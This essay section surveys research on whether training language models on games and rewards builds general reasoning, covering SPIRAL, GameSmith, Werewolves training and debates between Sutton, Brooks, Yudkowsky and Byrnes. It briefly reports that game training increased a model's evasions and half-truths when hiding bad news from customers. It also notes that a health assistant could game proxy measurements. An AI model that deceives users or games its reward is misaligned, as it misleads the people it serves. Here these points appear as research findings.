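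However, the count of actions covers only the test and leaves out everything a model learned in training, which Chollet's measure would count against the model. Private games prevent direct memorising, but 25 of the games are public, and a company could generate thousands like them for practice. A model that had practised on those would still have to learn each new game, much as AdA did in DeepMind's generated worlds, but its efficiency would be weaker evidence of how well it would learn something quite different.

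The games are also simpler than most situations people deal with. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize considers Astra real progress towards generalisation but does not claim it is a general intelligence.

Long professional tasks are a very different test. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports results from GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. It covers 11 fields and gives models up to eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored 10.9%, and Astra scored 9.6%. Safety filters lowered some scores in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, but every model also scored zero in law, which the filters don't explain.

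Most people without legal training would also score zero on a lawyer's work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI will probably combine abilities far above ours with mistakes few people would make, so neither isolated errors nor excellence at one kind of task can settle whether a system has general intelligence. GDPx does show that a system can learn a small, orderly game from scratch and still fail to finish a day's work among thousands of files. Ngo's third condition, acting coherently over a long time, may need its own selection pressure.

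The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence against the claim that today's methods can't produce efficient learners of unfamiliar games. It is much weaker evidence about whether the path to general intelligence is easy or hard. Astra and its rivals learned from human text before anyone selected them for success at tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which part of their ability came from selection. To find out, researchers have to train copies of one pretrained model on different tasks and compare how the copies do on problems that none of them practised.

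## Whether training on social games makes language models more generally capable

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on games against other agents and tested them on unrelated problems, mostly in mathematics. The models usually improve on these problems, but it is hard to tell whether they learned to reason from the games or only started using abilities they already had.

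### One model playing both sides

The best-known experiment comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*. They trained small, freely available models on three two-player games played in text:

- tic-tac-toe
- Kuhn poker, a miniature poker with three cards, in which each player gets one card and decides whether to bet
- a negotiation game, in which the players trade resources that each of them values differently

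Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a game, and one model plays both sides. A prompt tells it which side it is on.
2. On each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Only the move affects the game.
3. At the end the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. The program subtracts from each result the recent average for that side of that game.
5. If the answer is positive, training makes everything the model wrote for that side more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely.

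Nobody scores the model's reasoning directly, so a way of reasoning becomes more common only if it appears in games the model wins. The model plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves, which makes the games an autocurriculum.

Each side has its own average score, or baseline, because some sides are easier to win from. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, the second averages −0.4. Subtracting the baseline from a win's score of 1 gives 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A shared baseline would always be zero, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Both wins would then count as 1, and training would credit the first player's reasoning with an advantage that came from moving first. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its performance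 on general reasoning fell.

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six on mathematics and two on scientific and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 game recordings from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
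| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first row supports the idea that competition produces general reasoning. The model gained 10.5 points even though the games contained no mathematics problems, and it did better than a copy trained to imitate a model eight times its size. But training on poker alone produced nine-tenths of the full gain, raising the score to 43.4%. There is very little to learn from a game with three cards, so the training may have changed how the model approaches problems in general.

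Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for particular habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability, in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These counts show that the habits occur in both settings, but not that training on the games caused the model to use them in mathematics.

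The model can also apply a transferred habit incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples of transfer, it has to average an expression over every way of assigning six numbers to six letters. It finds the average of a product by multiplying the separate averages. That works only when the quantities are independent, and here they aren't, because a number assigned to one letter can't be assigned to another.

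Liu and colleagues also tried fixed opponents. Training against random moves made the model collapse. Training against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off, while the model's win rate against it rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model won 51% or 52% of its games against a version from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the challenge kept growing, but a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

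### Learning how to answer

Models labelled "Base" have only been pretrained. They continue text and don't reliably answer questions in the form a test expects. Any training that gets them to reason first and then state a clear answer should raise their scores, whatever its subject.

The game results suggest that much of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program making random moves won 24.5%. The model probably did worse than chance because it was failing to produce legal moves. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across those games and three it had not trained on. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, which is further trained to follow instructions, averaged 57.6%.

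The benchmark scores fit this explanation too. All three base models gained at least 8 points from self-play, while the Llama and DeepSeek models, which could already answer questions, gained 2.0 and 1.4. But this explanation can't be complete, because imitating expert games also teaches a model how to answer, and self-play beat imitation by 4.8 points on Qwen3-4B-Base.

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's code, as a comparison for its own method, and found a smaller effect. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of that gain came from one benchmark, and the score on another fell from 50% to 45%. The two papers also report different scores for the untrained model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 73.4% in one and 65.8% in the other. Differences in prompting and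 scoring can evidently change results almost as much as the training does.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks general

Feng and colleagues argue that winning is too crude a signal. A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is useless elsewhere, or by listing the cases and calculating expected values, which is useful in many places. SPIRAL rewards both equally. Stratagem has GPT-4 read the reasoning and changes the reward to

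*A* × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where *A* is the result after subtracting the baseline, φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. If a win is worth 0.6, φ is 0.5 and ψ is 1, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5.

Oddly, when the model loses and *A* is −1, fully abstract reasoning gets the full penalty, while reasoning that applies only to that game gets none. The formula therefore encourages abstract reasoning only if that reasoning tends to win or scores well on ψ.

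Stratagem raised the average on the eight benchmarks to 43.3%, well above the SPIRAL rerun. The gains were most striking on hard competition problems, but those tests are small. An annual AIME contest has 30 problems, so a rise from 10% to 20% means solving six instead of three. The model also improved by 10 points at writing short programs, although SPIRAL achieved nearly all of that gain without GPT-4's scores.

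Training on GPT-4's scores means the model is no longer selected purely for useful behaviour, because GPT-4 learned from human text what good reasoning looks like and its scores pass some of that on. Comparing the model with a copy trained only on those scores, with no reward for winning, would show how much the games contribute.

### More games, and a larger model to copy

If training on narrow games produces narrow skills, training on a wider range should help. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games within three templates based on SPIRAL's games. Each template's fixed code awards points and controls what each player can see. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if any outcome differs between the two versions. This produced 26 new games, which the system expanded by varying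 their rules, size and notation.

Smaller models first learned to imitate the reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B as it played the games against itself, then improved by self-play. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks after the imitation stage, with the same amount of training text in each row.

| What the model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 43.1% |
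| GameSmith's games | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| Reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8% | 53.7% |
| GameSmith's games with the reasoning removed | 28.8% | 8.4% |

Self-play then raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5% to 64.9%. So 17.0 points of the total 19.4-point gain came from imitating a larger model, and only 2.4 came from selection for winning. Self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points to the scores of the three other models that Li and colleagues tried.

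SPIRAL lacks the comparison in the fourth row. On Qwen3-4B-Base, written reasoning about ordinary problems helped almost as much as written reasoning about games, and on Mistral-Nemo it helped far more. Most of the benefit seems to come from the larger model's reasoning, whatever its subject. The last row also suggests this, although it exaggerates the effect, because copying bare moves also teaches a model to answer without thinking.

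The mathematics scores are harder for sceptics to explain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7% after imitating games and 40.6% after imitating the other problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the betting and negotiation games require a lot of arithmetic, for scoring hands and adding up resources. They also found that variety mattered more than quantity. Going from 4 to 23 families of games, with the number of recordings fixed, raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%, while adding recordings beyond about 1,000 made little difference. This supports training on many worlds, but it is mainly evidence about what models should imitate.

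### Games with allies and liars

Hidden-role games are closer than tic-tac-toe to the social life that Humphrey thought had shaped the mind. In Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, who choose someone to kill each night. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to execute a suspect. A good player has to work out who is lying, persuade the others and coordinate with allies.

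*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two similar games and tested it on three others. The model first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, then learned from winning and losing. In this second stage, it controlled one player, fixed copies of itself controlled that player's allies, and a much larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side. The model played from each starting position eight times and was rewarded for doing better than its average from that position.

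| Version of Qwen3-4B | Games won, trained | Games won, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy notes by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Main run, 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Main run, 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten lighter runs, average after 240 updates | 75.0% | 45.8% |

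Every run made the model much better at the games it practised, but the effect on held-out games was far less reliable. The main run gained almost 16 points over the untrained model, then lost most of them with further training. The second run reached 51.4% after 60 updates but had fallen below the untrained model by update 180. He and colleagues also used the held-out games to choose 180 updates as the main run's stopping point, which biases its 54.4% score upward. The ten lighter runs are better evidence because they had a fixed stopping point, though they used half as many games per update. All ten finished with higher scores than the model had after the imitation stage, by about 6 points on average.

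The held-out games also closely resembled the training games. On a wider set of 17 games, the model's rating rose by 42 points, enough to win about 56% of games against its earlier version. The improvement came from hidden-role games. The rating did not change significantly in three other categories, which covered simple strategic games, bluffing and social strategy. The smaller and larger Qwen3 models also improved at bargaining.

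The players' speeches show why the skills didn't transfer further. Villagers learned to coordinate their votes, which is useful in any game with a vote, and they voted for a hidden enemy more often in both trained and held-out games. But they often coordinated by repeating an ally's speech word for word. In one game, a villager named Shirley repeated a complaint that others were targeting Shirley. By 240 updates, the model's play in unfamiliar games was deteriorating badly. One player had to guess a secret word and gave its own clue, "moo", as the answer.

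Some of what the model learned in the games had an undesirable effect outside them. He and colleagues tested it on conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product. Outright lies fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. The share of honest answers did not change significantly.

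### When winning is too weak a signal

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026). They rewarded models only for winning and found no reliable improvement across six hidden-role games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. The outcome of a long conversation among several players gives little information about which remark helped.

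The models learned much better when the reward was for naming the hidden roles correctly. One model's accuracy rose from 46% to 65% in Werewolf and from about 55% to 78% in Avalon, another hidden-role game. Its accuracy rose most late in the game, when it had seen more votes and claims. The paper is unfinished and describes one of its curves as a placeholder for a run still in progress.

The model trained by He and colleagues may have learned from wins because it started by imitating strong players and because the researchers compared eight attempts at the same position. Zhang and colleagues' method is more dependable but gives up part of the original idea, because a designer who rewards correctly identifying liars has already decided which mental skill matters, instead of letting it emerge through selection.

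### How far the skills travel

In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that training a language model on social games improved its performance in other subjects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on murder mysteries, in which characters question each other and then vote on who the killer is. Their method marks every action by a winning character as good and every action by a losing character as bad, and balances the examples from the two sides. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, with smaller gains on tests of knowledge. Training on a complicated mystery helped more than training on a simple one.

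These gains are puzzling because training made the model worse at finding the killer in the mysteries. As the killer in complicated mysteries, the trained model won 53% of games against untrained villagers, up from 42% for the untrained model. As the villagers, it won 43% against an untrained killer, down from 58%. Its improvement in mathematics therefore probably did not come from better detective work.

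Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, studied transfer more systematically. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each of six tasks, including haggling over a price, dividing up goods, negotiating a job offer and scheduling a meeting, then tested every copy on all six. Each copy matched or beat much larger GPT-5 models on its own task and improved on others with a similar structure. Training on a task with many issues at once helped with nearly all the others, while training on tasks with an unusual structure helped with none. If the copies were developing general social intelligence, training on any of the six tasks should have helped at least a little with the rest.

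Sarangi and Salam (2026), as described by He and colleagues, found that small models trained on false-belief tasks improved on similar problems but not when the structure of the task changed. These tasks are a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, which should be the most portable social skill. In one example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model must say where Anna will look. A model can answer many of these questions by finding where the object was when Anna left, without any wider understanding of belief.

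Together these studies fit Ngo's hard paths hypothesis better than his easy paths hypothesis, at least for small models and a few kinds of game. The skills transfer to similar tasks, but less well as the structure of the task changes. The exception is the improvement in mathematics, which is very different from poker or a murder mystery, so it is especially important to know what caused that improvement.

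### Drawing out abilities or creating them

These models had already trained on worked mathematics problems, and probably on poker advice, before they played any games. Training on games could therefore raise their scores by creating a new ability or by getting them to use one they already had but rarely used. Either would improve the models, but only a new ability would support the claim that selection produces general thinking.

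*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have made the model do more of something it already did. One such habit was working through problems in computer code. Llama models usually gained little from random rewards.

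The spurious-rewards result makes the game experiments harder to interpret because most of them rely on Qwen models. Octothinker, the one Llama-based model that gained a lot in SPIRAL, had received extra training on mathematical text. Liu and colleagues reply that arbitrary rewards can't explain their results because training against a random opponent failed. This helps their case, but the rewards in that experiment weren't random, since good play still beats a random opponent more often. The spurious-rewards result also concerns an earlier generation of Qwen models and may not apply to the ones they used.

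Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to language models at all. One way to test this is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its score improves, but the model could already find the solution. If its success rate before training is zero, extra attempts don't help, and any success after training is something the model couldn't do before.

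Yue et al. (2025) used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. *ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite after much longer training, including on tasks that the original model never solved in any number of attempts. He et al. treat the question as open. The main scores for SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith measure success on a single attempt, so they can't show whether training on games lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

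AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create skill from nothing, though only at the game it practised. Learning a new skill and becoming more reliable at existing ones can also be hard to distinguish. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 0.6% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

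### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with several pretrained models from different companies and train copies of each in four ways, with the same number of updates and about the same amount of written reasoning:

- on social games, with rewards for winning
- on the same games, with the results shuffled so that a reward says nothing about how the model played
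- on puzzles for one player, with rewards for solving them
- on the same games, with rewards only for legal, properly stated moves

The fourth version would measure how much a model gains just from learning how to answer. Researchers would then test all the copies on new games of the same kind, other games, and mathematics and planning problems. They would also test the untrained model with the best prompt they could find, and give it thousands of attempts at each problem.

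| Explanation | Real or shuffled results | Social games or solo puzzles | Untrained model with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training teaches the model how to answer | Similar gains | Similar gains | Catches up |
| Rewards draw out reasoning it already had | Real results help more | Similar gains | Catches up |
| Dealing with others creates new reasoning | Real results help more | Social games help more | Does not catch up |

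Each version would need many runs. In He and colleagues' ten lighter runs, scores on held-out games had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With one run per version, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 3.3 × √2, or 4.7 points, so even a 9-point gap could be chance. Ten runs per version would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points and make a 3-point gap detectable. Mathematics benchmarks may vary less than games, but a single run is still weak evidence for gains as small as MARO's. Researchers should also decide when to stop training by using games that are not in the final tests.

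Even this design would leave some doubt about what was in the models' pretraining text. To reduce that doubt, researchers could remove every calculation of expected value from the text, pretrain a small model on the rest, and then train it on poker. If the model began weighing outcomes by their probabilities in problems about insurance or the weather, it would have learned a general method from the game that was not in the text. The main difficulty is that a model small enough to pretrain this way might know too little to learn anything from the game.

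## Building cognition in, or learning it from human text

The models in these game experiments were trained on human text before they played any games, and people designed their networks and training programs, so selection for useful behaviour was only one source of their abilities. Some researchers think designers should build in much more of a system's thinking, while others think human text already supplies most of what it needs.

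### Designing a mind on purpose

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued for design. He described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of parts that depend on one another, much as organs do. An animal dies without its heart, for example. A designer therefore has to work out what each part of a mind does for the others. Yudkowsky arranged the parts in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

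Yudkowsky blamed AI's early failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle lies behind all of intelligence. Each project picked a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and left out the rest. Neural networks and evolutionary search were popular partly because researchers could use them without first building anything like a memory or a sense of sight. He accepted that people could train them on many problems, but that does not make the resulting system able to handle many problems itself.

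His best argument is that an engineer can plan ahead and evolution can't. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each depending on a separate gene that a fifth of the population carries. Only one animal in 3,125 (0.2⁵) will have a complete eye, so a gene for one part brings little benefit until the others are common. Each part must therefore spread because it is useful for some other reason, whereas an engineer can install all five together. The same problem arises for the simulated animal when its map, timer and forecast of the rival beat a fixed route only in combination.

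That advantage is little use to a designer who doesn't know which parts a mind needs, and Yudkowsky warned that it is easy to leave out a necessary one. For example, a designer might leave out an equivalent of the brain area that recognises faces because it seems too specialised for an AI to need, although evidence from brain damage suggests that people also use that area to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

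### What "emergence" explains

Supporters of selection often say that intelligence will emerge. Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) objects that this explains nothing, because everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can't predict anything new about how minds behave. He suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence conveys any less. He accepts the claim that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when physicists derive chemistry from the interactions of atoms.

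*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergence" does convey something, that a whole has properties its parts lack. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 post, criticizes Yudkowsky for attacking weak versions of the idea instead of engaging with its leading proponents. It recalls an exchange in which a commenter called superconductivity a perfect example of emergence, and Yudkowsky agreed but added that non-superconductivity was one too.

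The replies justify using "emergence" as a description, but Yudkowsky was criticising its use as an explanation. His criticism doesn't apply to selection itself, which is a specific mechanism. It does apply to anyone who says that general intelligence will emerge from a "rich enough" world without saying how rich, or which ability should appear first. The world-model theorem is a better kind of claim because it states how accurate an agent's model must be, given how well the agent achieves goals of a certain depth.

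### What infants bring to a new problem

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) draws on child psychology to identify the parts a mind needs. By about two months, infants have an intuitive physics, expecting objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Infants also develop an intuitive psychology, expecting other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.

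Suppose one person walks towards a box and another blocks the way. An observer could follow the rule that people who block others are bad. The rule fails if the box contains something harmful that the first person doesn't know about. An exception for that case fails if the first person knows about it and wants it anyway. Each new case needs another exception, but an observer who represents what both people want and believe can handle all of them.

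Lake and colleagues' main test case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned from the screen and the score, practised for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player with about two hours' practice. Later versions reached 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was barely better than random play after two hours of practice. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional within 20 minutes. People can also adopt a new goal at once, such as scoring as little as possible or only just beating a friend, while DQN would have needed retraining.

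A reviewer objected that people come to the game with years of experience, while DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They took no position on whether the early abilities are innate or learned, so their evidence supports giving a system prior knowledge, but not necessarily writing it by hand. GPT-6 Astra's later success at unfamiliar games is consistent with this, since it learned most of its prior knowledge through training.

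Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a compromise in which people arrange the parts and training fills them in. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of different actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The design also has a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the task. The world model predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every detail, because nobody can predict the movement of each leaf on a tree and few tasks require it.

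In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta tested part of this design with V-JEPA 2. The network learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had never trained. It chose actions using a procedure that people wrote, which relied on the network's learned predictions. Doing short tasks with a single arm is far from general intelligence, but it shows that a designed planner can work with a learned model.

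### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argues that building in human knowledge helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but that progress then levels off and general methods using far more computation overtake the knowledge-based ones. Computers improve little during a typical project, so adding knowledge looks like the best option. For example, if expert knowledge helps a program as much as a tenfold increase in computation, and computation per dollar doubles every two years, a rival without that knowledge catches up in less than seven years.

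Sutton's examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation beat them. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* reports that a later review of 20 years of computer vision papers found strong support for the pattern. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in even basic ideas about space, objects and other agents, which Lake and colleagues consider essential. He wants designers to build in only the methods that discover such ideas.

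A week later, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design had moved to other parts of the work. The best-known image networks used convolution, a structure that applies the same detector everywhere in a picture. Their designers had thus built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere, which Brooks thought would take many orders of magnitude more computation to learn from scratch. People also chose the rest of the network's structure and labelled millions of images.

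He gave an example of what happens when a network lacks useful built-in knowledge. One trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light.

Brooks also wanted researchers to count the total cost. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts and a human brain about 20, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. More computation became available than he expected, but much of the growth came from higher spending, which supports his worry that only very large companies could afford it.

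Sutton's and Brooks's positions are closer than they sound. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. His evidence shows that detailed knowledge of a subject loses its value as computers improve, while Brooks's shows that a good general structure may keep its value.

Combining hand-made parts is a separate problem, as Clune stressed when he proposed AI-generating algorithms. The most ambitious efforts he knew of combined roughly six to thirteen parts, and their builders couldn't measure what each one contributed. If a mind needed 40 parts and designers had three versions of each, there would be about 10¹⁹ combinations. Engineers can rule most of these out by understanding how the parts work, but this gets harder when each part is a trained network that nobody fully understands.

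The bitter lesson supports both selecting for useful behaviour and training on text over building knowledge in, because both methods use enormous amounts of computation and require few hand-written rules. It therefore doesn't show that selecting for useful behaviour is the best use of computation.

### Engineers in the place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that supporters of selection have misread the evolutionary precedent. Evolution searched for a learning algorithm, and each person then used that algorithm to learn nearly everything they know. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects engineers to take evolution's place by writing the learning algorithm themselves. He compares the human genome to the code for training an AI, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained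 system.

He objects to the idea that a search will do most of the design work and produce a system that can then learn without further help from the search. His objection doesn't extend to automatic search in general, which engineers already use to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network.

Byrnes argues that automatic search suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks has to deal with many shapes and colours, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run. They rest on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen once will probably appear again, and people invented all the well-known ones.

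Each candidate has to learn before anyone can judge it, so the time per trial limits the search. Byrnes expects an early general learner to need at least weeks or months to acquire common sense. At one month per trial, a search could make only 120 successive changes in ten years. Running many candidates at once would help, but it would be very expensive. Programmers would surely look at the failures and think of improvements instead of waiting for the search to find them.

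A learner found by search would also run inefficiently. If it needed memory, the search might build it out of a neural network's matrix multiplications, although the computer's memory chips do the job far faster. Programmers who understood the algorithm could use the chips instead.

Byrnes admits that his argument is weakest against a system that leaves training with a lot of knowledge and can keep adding to it by itself. He doubts that training would produce such a system, because knowledge can take the place of learning. For example, if the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, a system that already knows the biology doesn't need to learn from the book.

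This problem doesn't arise when the answer changes every time, as in the lever-pulling example. AdA and Astra both learned new tasks after training, so they did, at least on a small scale, what Byrnes thought unlikely. Neither shows that such learning can continue indefinitely, which he thinks general intelligence needs.

His claim that people invent the learning algorithms may also have an exception. The newsletter article *DeepMind built an AI that invents* reports that David Silver, then at DeepMind, described a system that used reinforcement learning to discover its own reinforcement learning algorithms, and that these outperformed all the human-made ones. But people still had to design the system that ran the search.

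The objection also changes how much computation general intelligence is likely to need. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in 30 years. This is roughly 500 times less than Grok 4's training run, and a tiny fraction of what a full rerun of evolution would take. If Byrnes is right, companies have long had enough computation and lack only the right algorithm. Selection for useful behaviour could still play a part in that algorithm, because people and animals learn partly from reward, but the ability to learn would not have to emerge from selection.

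### Which parts of a current system people design

Today's systems mix design and selection. Byrnes points to AlphaStar, whose designers wrote every part of a complicated learning method and left the search to find the network's weights and perhaps a few settings. A current language model that reasons before it answers divides up in a similar way:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Structure of the network | People, sometimes helped by automatic search |
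| Rule for adjusting the weights | People |
| Pretraining text | Written mostly by people, chosen by the developers |
| Weights, including any world model or planning method | Training |
| Practice tasks and the checks that decide rewards | People and, increasingly, other programs |
| Habits of reasoning | Human text, then whatever earned reward |
| Software for notes, tools and memory | People |

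Developers specify how the system learns and what it practises, but not how it thinks. They have designed very little of the mind, in Yudkowsky's terms, but have put a great deal of human intelligence into it, in Brooks's terms.

### What predicting text selects for

During pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty is

−log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the passage reads "17 × 24 =". A model that gives 408 a probability of one in a thousand gets a penalty of about 10 bits, and one that gives it 90% gets about 0.15. Text contains too many different sums to memorise, so a model that finds some way of multiplying will do better. Nobody tells it how.

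Pretraining is selection for useful behaviour, with prediction as the task. It has produced the most general AI systems so far, and networks trained only to predict can learn internal models, as Othello-GPT did. Supporters of the strategy can fairly claim this as a success for their main idea, that training on results alone can produce the processes needed to achieve them.

On the other reading, pretraining avoids the hard part. The text contains 408 because somebody had already done the multiplication. Writers supplied the concepts, the arguments and often every step of the working, all of which an animal among regrowing bushes would have to discover for itself. The success of pretraining is therefore weak evidence about whether a world of rivals and scattered food could produce general intelligence in a system that starts with nothing.

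Prediction also rewards a model for repeating people's mistakes, because this first stage of training selects for what people would write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of writers get a puzzle wrong in the same way. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% gets an average penalty of about 3.05 bits, while one that copies the writers' 70–30 split gets 0.88 bits. A model can still learn which writers tend to be right, and later training can encourage it to answer as they would.

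Human evolution makes the contrast less sharp. If Henrich and other cultural theorists are right, individual people also owe most of their abilities to what others discovered. In that case, a model that learns from text misses less of the human route to intelligence than it seems to. But it still skips the long period in which people built up that knowledge, and any system meant to go beyond human knowledge will need some way of discovering things for itself.

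### The argument for an era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) centres on this need. Silver and Sutton say human data gave AI a breadth that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero lacked. But they argue that good text is running out, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from it. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. People moved beyond such explanations by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

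In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and find their own ways of reasoning. They argue that rewards should come from the results of an agent's actions. For example, a cake recipe should be rewarded according to how the cake tastes to people who eat it. If experts instead score the recipe by reading it, they are only predicting the taste, and an agent trained on their scores can't discover a good recipe that they underrate.

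Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose developers rewarded it for solving problems instead of teaching it how to solve them.

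Mathematics is an unusually easy case, because a program can check a formal proof reliably and quickly. A health assistant might have to wait three months to find out whether its advice had improved someone's fitness, so it would get only 40 results per person in ten years. It could learn from millions of users, or from daily measurements such as heart rate and sleep. But these measurements are only a rough guide to health, and the assistant could improve them without making anyone healthier.

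Silver and Sutton suggest letting users correct the reward. A neural network would combine measurements into a reward based on the user's goal, and change how it combined them based on the user's satisfaction. This is more flexible than the single fixed reward that Silver, Sutton and two colleagues discussed in 2021. It also depends more on people, because their judgements help define success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

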